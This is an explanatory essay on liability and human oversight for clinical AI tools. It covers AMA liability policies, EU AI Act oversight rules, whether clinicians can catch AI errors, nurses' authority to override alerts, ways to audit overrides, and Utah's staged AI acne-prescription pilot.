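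On 29 October, the AMA released a second framework, this one specifically on liability. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Such a clause makes one party to a contract cover the other's legal losses. If a hospital has agreed to indemnify a vendor and a patient wins a case against that vendor, the hospital pays. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) presents the framework as a more detailed follow-up to the AMA's recent guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI.

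Under its policy of 9 November, the AMA will lobby for legislation to stop patients from holding physicians liable for rejecting an AI recommendation or not using the tool, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. When a defective product harms a patient, the policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable instead of the physician.

The AMA also wants to protect physicians who follow AI, though these proposals are not yet law. Bettelheim reports that the protection would apply when a product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. If a hospital, insurer or vendor required a particular product, that organisation would be responsible for harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

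In one of the AMA's examples, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation using incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. It seems unfair to blame a physician for an error they could not have found, but some missing inputs are easy to notice. For example, a doctor can see whether a blood count is back before relying on an early sepsis score. Protection from blame ought to depend on what the physician could reasonably have noticed.

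### The case against a shield

Patients could be worse off if the law protected physicians before making it easier to sue developers. Cohen told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to get information about how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused the harm. The developer, hospital and doctor may also blame one another, or have contracts that shift liability between them. If the law protected the doctor and a licence like the one in Alabama protected the developer, an injured patient might have nobody to sue successfully.

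Shielding doctors from liability when they override AI could also protect careless ones. Negligence law already allows a doctor to reject AI advice for good reasons, so a new law would mainly help careful doctors whom a jury would wrongly blame and careless doctors whom it would rightly blame. The mock-jury results suggest that some careful doctors would be wrongly blamed, but they don't show how many. Jurors have some reason to be harsher when the AI flagged the abnormality, because a flag from an accurate tool should make a radiologist look again.

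Making it legally safe to decline advice could also worsen under-reliance. The clinicians in Cabitza and colleagues' experiments often rejected correct advice. They faced no legal risk, so fear of a lawsuit couldn't have deterred them, and clinicians in practice might behave the same way if the law protected them. A narrower law could protect only physicians who recorded a sensible reason when they declined the advice. That would add paperwork, but it would also stop doctors from inventing a reason after a patient sued.

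Developers can argue that the AMA wants physicians to have the final say without full responsibility for it. This objection is fair when a physician had good information about the tool and was free to ignore it, but much weaker when the developer withheld performance data or the hospital made the tool compulsory. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has asked the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk, and would presumably object to broad new liability on similar grounds.

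Some legal scholars agree with part of the AMA's position. Cohen would hold developers and hospitals partly responsible, but that doesn't require immunity for doctors. Michelle Mello of Stanford told Medical Brief that courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues. If so, there may be less need for a special law, although doctors wouldn't know what courts expect until enough cases had been decided.

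Anand and Sinha propose dividing responsibility differently in the UK. Clinicians would keep primary responsibility, vendors would pay for defective designs or updates, and a no-fault fund would cover the remaining cases. They also recommend recording which version of the software the clinician used, because an update can change how it performs. The fund would help with Cohen's problem, since patients could be compensated without proving who made the mistake. It would need funding, though, and might do little to make anyone more careful.

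### Does fear of a lawsuit push clinicians to follow advice they doubt?

The researchers who ran the mock-jury studies think fear of blame could influence clinicians' decisions. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the Nature Health paper, argues in Penn State's statement that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious. Patients then face extra tests, discomfort and anxiety. Bernstein shares this concern about defensive medicine, which means ordering care mainly to reduce legal risk.

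The thyroid example shows how this could happen. The endocrinologist should decline the biopsy at an 8.5% chance of cancer, because the threshold is 10%. Suppose fear of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer feel twice as bad to the doctor. The ratio of harms rises from 9 to 18 and the threshold falls to about 5%, so the doctor now does the biopsy. Biopsying all 212 flagged nodules would find 18 cancers, a benefit of 162 units to patients, but the 194 needless biopsies would cause 194 units of harm.

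Fear of lawsuits pushes clinicians to order more tests, which matches the AI's advice only when the AI flags a problem. After an all-clear, a nervous doctor may order a scan anyway, because patients are more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over an extra scan. The mock-jury results suggest that the all-clear would give the doctor little legal protection. This fear could therefore make clinicians rely too much on the AI's mistaken flags and too little on its correct all-clears.

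Treatment recommendations may work differently, because treating a patient can be the riskier option. A doctor who doubts an alert's advice to give fluids might fear a lawsuit either way, since the patient could die of untreated sepsis or of fluid overload. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes a similar "no-win" position, in which physicians are accountable for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand.

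There is little direct evidence on whether the risk of blame changes clinicians' decisions. The mock-jury studies only measured how people judge radiologists. The nurses in the Black Book poll who didn't feel safe overriding AI may have been more worried about their managers than about a court. Researchers could test the effect of legal risk by giving clinicians identical cases and AI advice, and telling only some of them that the law protects reasonable overrides.

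Legal risk could also discourage clinicians from asking AI for advice at all. The American Medical Association says concerns over liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI. A doctor who never consults a chatbot leaves no record of rejecting a correct diagnosis. The November policy would protect that doctor as well, even if the chatbot would have identified the disease.

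## Can clinician review serve as the safety check that regulators assume?

Regulators expect clinicians to catch an AI tool's errors, and patients can sue clinicians who miss them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The three sets of rules differ more than this summary suggests, and none ensures that the review works.

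### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty of human oversight, but its rules for medical AI don't apply yet. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*). Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, usually a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

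An endocrinologist in the EU would therefore have to be able to override the thyroid software. But Article 14 doesn't require them to approve every output, and it gives no standard for deciding when to override.

Most AI medical devices count as high-risk under the EU AI Act because EU device law requires an independent body to assess them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The high-risk rules were due to apply to these devices from August 2027, but a law passed in July 2026 postponed this to 2 August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). High-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as emergency triage software, must comply from 2 December 2027. Those already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*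 (2026).

The July law also weakened an existing duty. Hospitals and developers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support staff learning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change by citing the burden on smaller organisations. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared for the original rules.

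The rules could change again before 2028, because the European Commission can now limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing this duplication but wanted health institutions to keep rules on human supervision of high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exempting devices from the AI Act could put patients at risk. The warning may still be right, even though TÜV-Verband's members would presumably lose some work if fewer products needed testing.

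The FDA exempts some decision-support software from regulation partly because a professional can review the basis for its recommendations, so the clinician's check takes the place of the regulator's. Software can meet this condition even if no clinician ever reviews the basis. A doctor who has no time to read it receives the same recommendation, and the FDA hasn't assessed the software that produced it.

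The WHO's 2021 guidance, which is not binding, suggests that professionals, patients and designers decide together where people should supervise an AI system, both before and after it produces an output. This is broader than asking a doctor to approve each result, and it allows most of the alternatives below.

### Time, reasoning and the ability to detect errors

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on a "clinician in the loop" assumes three things that clinicians often lack: time to check the tool's output, access to its reasoning, and the ability to detect and correct its errors. If any of these is missing, the clinician becomes responsible for the tool's safety without being able to ensure it.

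A doctor who received 40 AI outputs in a shift and spent three minutes checking each would need two hours. Most doctors don't have two hours, so they will check some outputs and approve the rest without checking them. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that oversight often becomes superficial review and cursory approval. A hospital could give its doctors the two hours, but that might use up the savings it bought the tool for.

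The premise about reasoning seems weaker. Adam Hart didn't need to know how the sepsis software worked to see that his patient had a dialysis catheter. Explanations also didn't protect clinicians from a biased tool in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, so showing clinicians how a tool works might not help much.

The most serious problem is whether clinicians can detect errors. Even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study, and some errors show up only across hundreds of patients. Review is weakest when the clinician and the tool make the same mistake. Rosenbacke and others, cited by Omeljančiuk and colleagues, estimated that AI wrongly confirms a clinician's first assessment in 5–30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the tool are. The power to override doesn't help in these cases because the clinician and the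 tool agree.

A regulator that overestimates how many errors clinicians catch could accept a tool that it should have rejected. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and the regulator assumes that clinicians will catch 95% of the errors. It would then expect errors to reach 0.5% of patients. If clinicians actually catch 60%, errors reach 4% of patients, eight times as many. That figure excludes the errors clinicians introduce by rejecting correct recommendations.

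Catching 60% of errors is still useful, as long as clinicians don't change too many right answers to wrong ones. The BMJ argument by Toro-Tobon and colleagues therefore works against treating review as a failsafe, as they intended, but it doesn't show that hospitals should abolish review.

### The case for keeping the power to refuse

Omeljančiuk and colleagues, bioethicists in Lithuania, agree with much of this analysis but want clinicians to have more control. They note that the AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of over-reliance, but argue that awareness doesn't protect anyone if accepting the output is easiest.

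They start by arguing that someone has to be answerable for deciding what should be done for a patient, and that an AI system can't be. The system can estimate what is wrong and what could be done, but what should be done also depends on the patient's values and circumstances. A clinician who can't decline a recommendation can't sensibly be held accountable for it. Clinicians have a duty to consult an accurate tool, but not to defer to it.

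From this they derive five requirements for what they call meaningful human control:

- Clinical judgement takes priority over the tool's output.
- Nobody forces clinicians to follow the tool.
- Clinicians can trace how the tool contributed to a decision and, as far as possible, get an explanation.
- Patients know when AI is involved in their care.
- Clinicians choose which of the hospital's available tools to use for a patient.

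The second is the most practical. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want departing from the output to be as easy as accepting it. That would rule out software that moves on to the next scan when a radiologist agrees but demands a reason when they disagree. It also counts against the arrangement in the thyroid case, where only an override requires a justification.

This conflicts with the BMJ argument less than it seems. Toro-Tobon and colleagues doubt that clinicians can catch a tool's errors, while Omeljančiuk and colleagues defend their right to refuse its advice. A hospital can let the endocrinologist decline a biopsy for a patient who dreads surgery, and still not rely on the endocrinologist to notice every nodule that the software has misgraded.

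The harder case is a hospital that finds its clinicians' overrides do more harm than good. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that declining to use a proven tool without justification is a professional failure. But they put the clinician's moral agency ahead of technical performance when the two conflict. A patient harmed by a needless override might reasonably disagree, particularly if the decision was narrow, such as a drug dose, and had little to do with their values.

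*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight of AI necessary. This preference is a good reason to keep a doctor involved, but it isn't evidence that the doctor catches errors.

### Who can in fact override?

Clinician review does little as a safety check if the clinician needs permission to override the tool. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary by van de Sande and two colleagues that sets four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Nurses may be the first to see that an alert doesn't fit the patient, but they often lack the authority to challenge it.

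*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Lisa Bannon, The Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes a cancer nurse in California, Melissa Beebe, who received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can also raise the white blood cell count. The hospital's rules required nurses to follow a protocol after an alert. Beebe could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she was wrong, so she drew the patient's blood.

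The blood test may still have been sensible, because leukaemia makes infections more dangerous and a blood test does little harm compared with leaving sepsis untreated. But Beebe risked punishment only if she overrode the alert, so we cannot tell from her compliance whether she believed it. In Hart's case, the treatment was dangerous.

Some general laws protect nurses who refuse. In Texas, an employer may not punish a nurse for refusing to do something that would violate nursing rules, if the nurse gives that reason at the time. A nurse in Hart's position could probably have relied on such a law, since the fluids would have exposed his patient to serious harm. Beebe probably couldn't have, because an unnecessary blood test is unlikely to break any rule. Most doubtful alerts are presumably more like hers. A union contract could go further and bar discipline for any override made in good faith.

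Physicians' organisations have concentrated on their own members' authority. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the AMA adopted a policy in 2026 that AI tools for functions such as diagnosis and prescribing must be part of a physician-led team. A nurse on that team might still have to find a physician before ignoring an alert. In the EU, Article 26 should eventually make that requirement harder to defend, because a hospital that names a nurse as the overseer but doesn't let the nurse depart from the protocol has not given the nurse the necessary authority.

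A hospital could address part of the problem by letting nurses pause a treatment but not cancel it. After a sepsis alert, the nurse could withhold the fluids, continue the blood tests, and call a physician, who would have to respond within a few minutes. The pause would need a short time limit, because delay is dangerous if the alert is right.

### Testing the tool before clinicians rely on it

If clinicians can't find a tool's errors one patient at a time, someone has to look for them in groups of patients. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, divides this work among central bodies such as the FDA or national accreditation laboratories, the hospital that plans to use the tool, and the clinician. A large share currently falls to the clinician, who is the worst placed to measure error rates.

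A hospital can record a tool's output for a few months without showing it to staff, then compare the output with what happened to the patients. Nobody's care changes, and the clinicians' opinions stay independent of the tool. For the thyroid software, such a test could measure how often the software flags cancers that look benign to an endocrinologist, a figure missing from the earlier calculations.

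The main difficulty is the number of patients needed. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs about 2,000 patients to get 100 cases. If the tool catches 60 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. If 3% of benign-looking nodules are cancer, finding 100 cancers would take more than 3,000 nodules, each with a biopsy or long follow-up. A small clinic can't do this, so it would have to pool its results with other clinics or rely on a central laboratory.

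A test done before launch also goes out of date when the software or the patient population changes. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* recommends ongoing audits and governance committees drawn from several disciplines, partly so that legal liability doesn't shift entirely to frontline doctors.

### Which overrides were right?

Hospitals can easily count overrides, but the override rate alone is a poor measure of safety. The table shows three invented hospitals, each with 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations.

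| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 10 | 270 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 100 | 60 |

Hospitals A and B have the same override rate, but patients at B receive 25 times as many wrong decisions. Hospital C has a poor tool and a high override rate, yet its clinicians make fewer wrong decisions than B's. Lowering C's override rate to 2% would do a great deal of harm.

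To tell these hospitals apart, reviewers have to find out which recommendations were right. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends recording disagreements between clinicians and AI for quality review. Reviewing them is a good start because it shows whether the overrides helped. At Hospital B, reviewers who checked all 20 overrides would find that ten corrected an error and ten introduced one, leaving the total number of errors unchanged.

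But reviewing only the disagreements would miss B's main problem, the 90 wrong recommendations that clinicians accepted. The hospital would also have to check a random sample of the 980 accepted recommendations. A sample of 100 would contain about nine errors at B and probably none at A. Only this sample would show how many errors get past the clinicians, and so whether their review works as a safety check.

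The reviewers should judge each sampled case without seeing the tool's answer, or they may repeat the clinician's mistake. Where possible, they should compare the decision with the patient's later diagnosis instead of relying on opinion. Managers should keep the results separate from discipline, since clinicians who expect punishment for a wrong override will probably stop overriding the tool.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

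Review can also become less strict as evidence about a tool accumulates. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, propose sorting AI advice by risk before a service opens. Some advice would go straight to patients with standard safeguards, some would need a professional's confirmation, and some would trigger a referral. Their scheme covers only exercise advice, and nobody has validated it.

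Utah is trying something similar with prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician's role changes in three stages:

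| Stage | What the physician does | What the review can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | Stops a wrong prescription before the patient uses it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | Corrects a wrong prescription, perhaps after some harm |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Shows how often the AI is wrong, but protects few individual patients |

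By the last stage, the physician audits a small sample of the tool's outputs instead of approving each one. This largely answers the BMJ paper's point about time, because a physician can examine a small sample carefully. But the physician also loses the chance to stop most individual errors, so the early stages have to show that serious errors are rare.

Reviewing the first few hundred prescriptions is enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. If they find none in the first 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one prescription in 1,000 would have only a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500. These figures assume that reviewers notice every mistake. If they notice only half, the true rate could be as high as about 6% after they find none in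 100 prescriptions.

The physicians in the first stage also approve a recommendation that is already in front of them, which is the arrangement Toro-Tobon and colleagues criticise. If they approve 99 of 100 recommendations, the AI may be very good or the physicians may be deferring to it. It would help to distinguish the two if a dermatologist prescribed for some of the patients without seeing the AI's choice.

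For acne creams, these limits are probably tolerable, because most mistakes would cause irritation or a few weeks of ineffective treatment. Retinoid creams, a common acne treatment, are an exception because doctors generally avoid prescribing them during pregnancy. If the AI failed to ask about pregnancy, a physician who reviewed only its record of the conversation might notice the omission but couldn't tell whether the patient was pregnant. The same schedule would be much too short for a drug such as insulin, where an error rate of 0.6% could mean several deaths among a thousand patients.

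A schedule that reduces review over time also needs a way to increase it again. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, a weekly sample of 20 prescriptions would turn up an error only about once every five weeks, so a gradual decline in accuracy could go unnoticed for months. The pilot could reasonably return to the first stage after a software update, because the earlier results describe a different version.

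The AMA's framework for agentic AI, published eight days after the pilot began, states as a general principle that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", as Kallur reports. Under the framework, health care providers should first establish what clinical function the AI performs, for which patients and in what setting. They should then ask what evidence shows that it can do this, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the outcome. The AMA wants them to revisit the questions about evidence and authority often as results come in.

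Utah's pilot does well on function and authority because the AI treats one condition from a short list. The framework is less useful for deciding when to move to the next stage. It sets no error rate or number of patients, so a state that followed it could choose 100 patients or 10,000.

It is also hard to reconcile with the AMA's other positions. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (American Medical Association, 2026), submitted to the AMA in March, called for model laws under which AI could not substitute for a physician in prescribing, and the policies that delegates adopted in June describe AI as an assistive tool. If a tool's authority depends on evidence, one that kept performing well could eventually prescribe with no physician involved in most cases, as Nolla's may after its 500th patient. But if a physician must always direct the tool, good results could reduce checking but never remove the physician.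 The AMA hasn't had to choose between these positions while the evidence is so limited, but the results from Utah may force it to.
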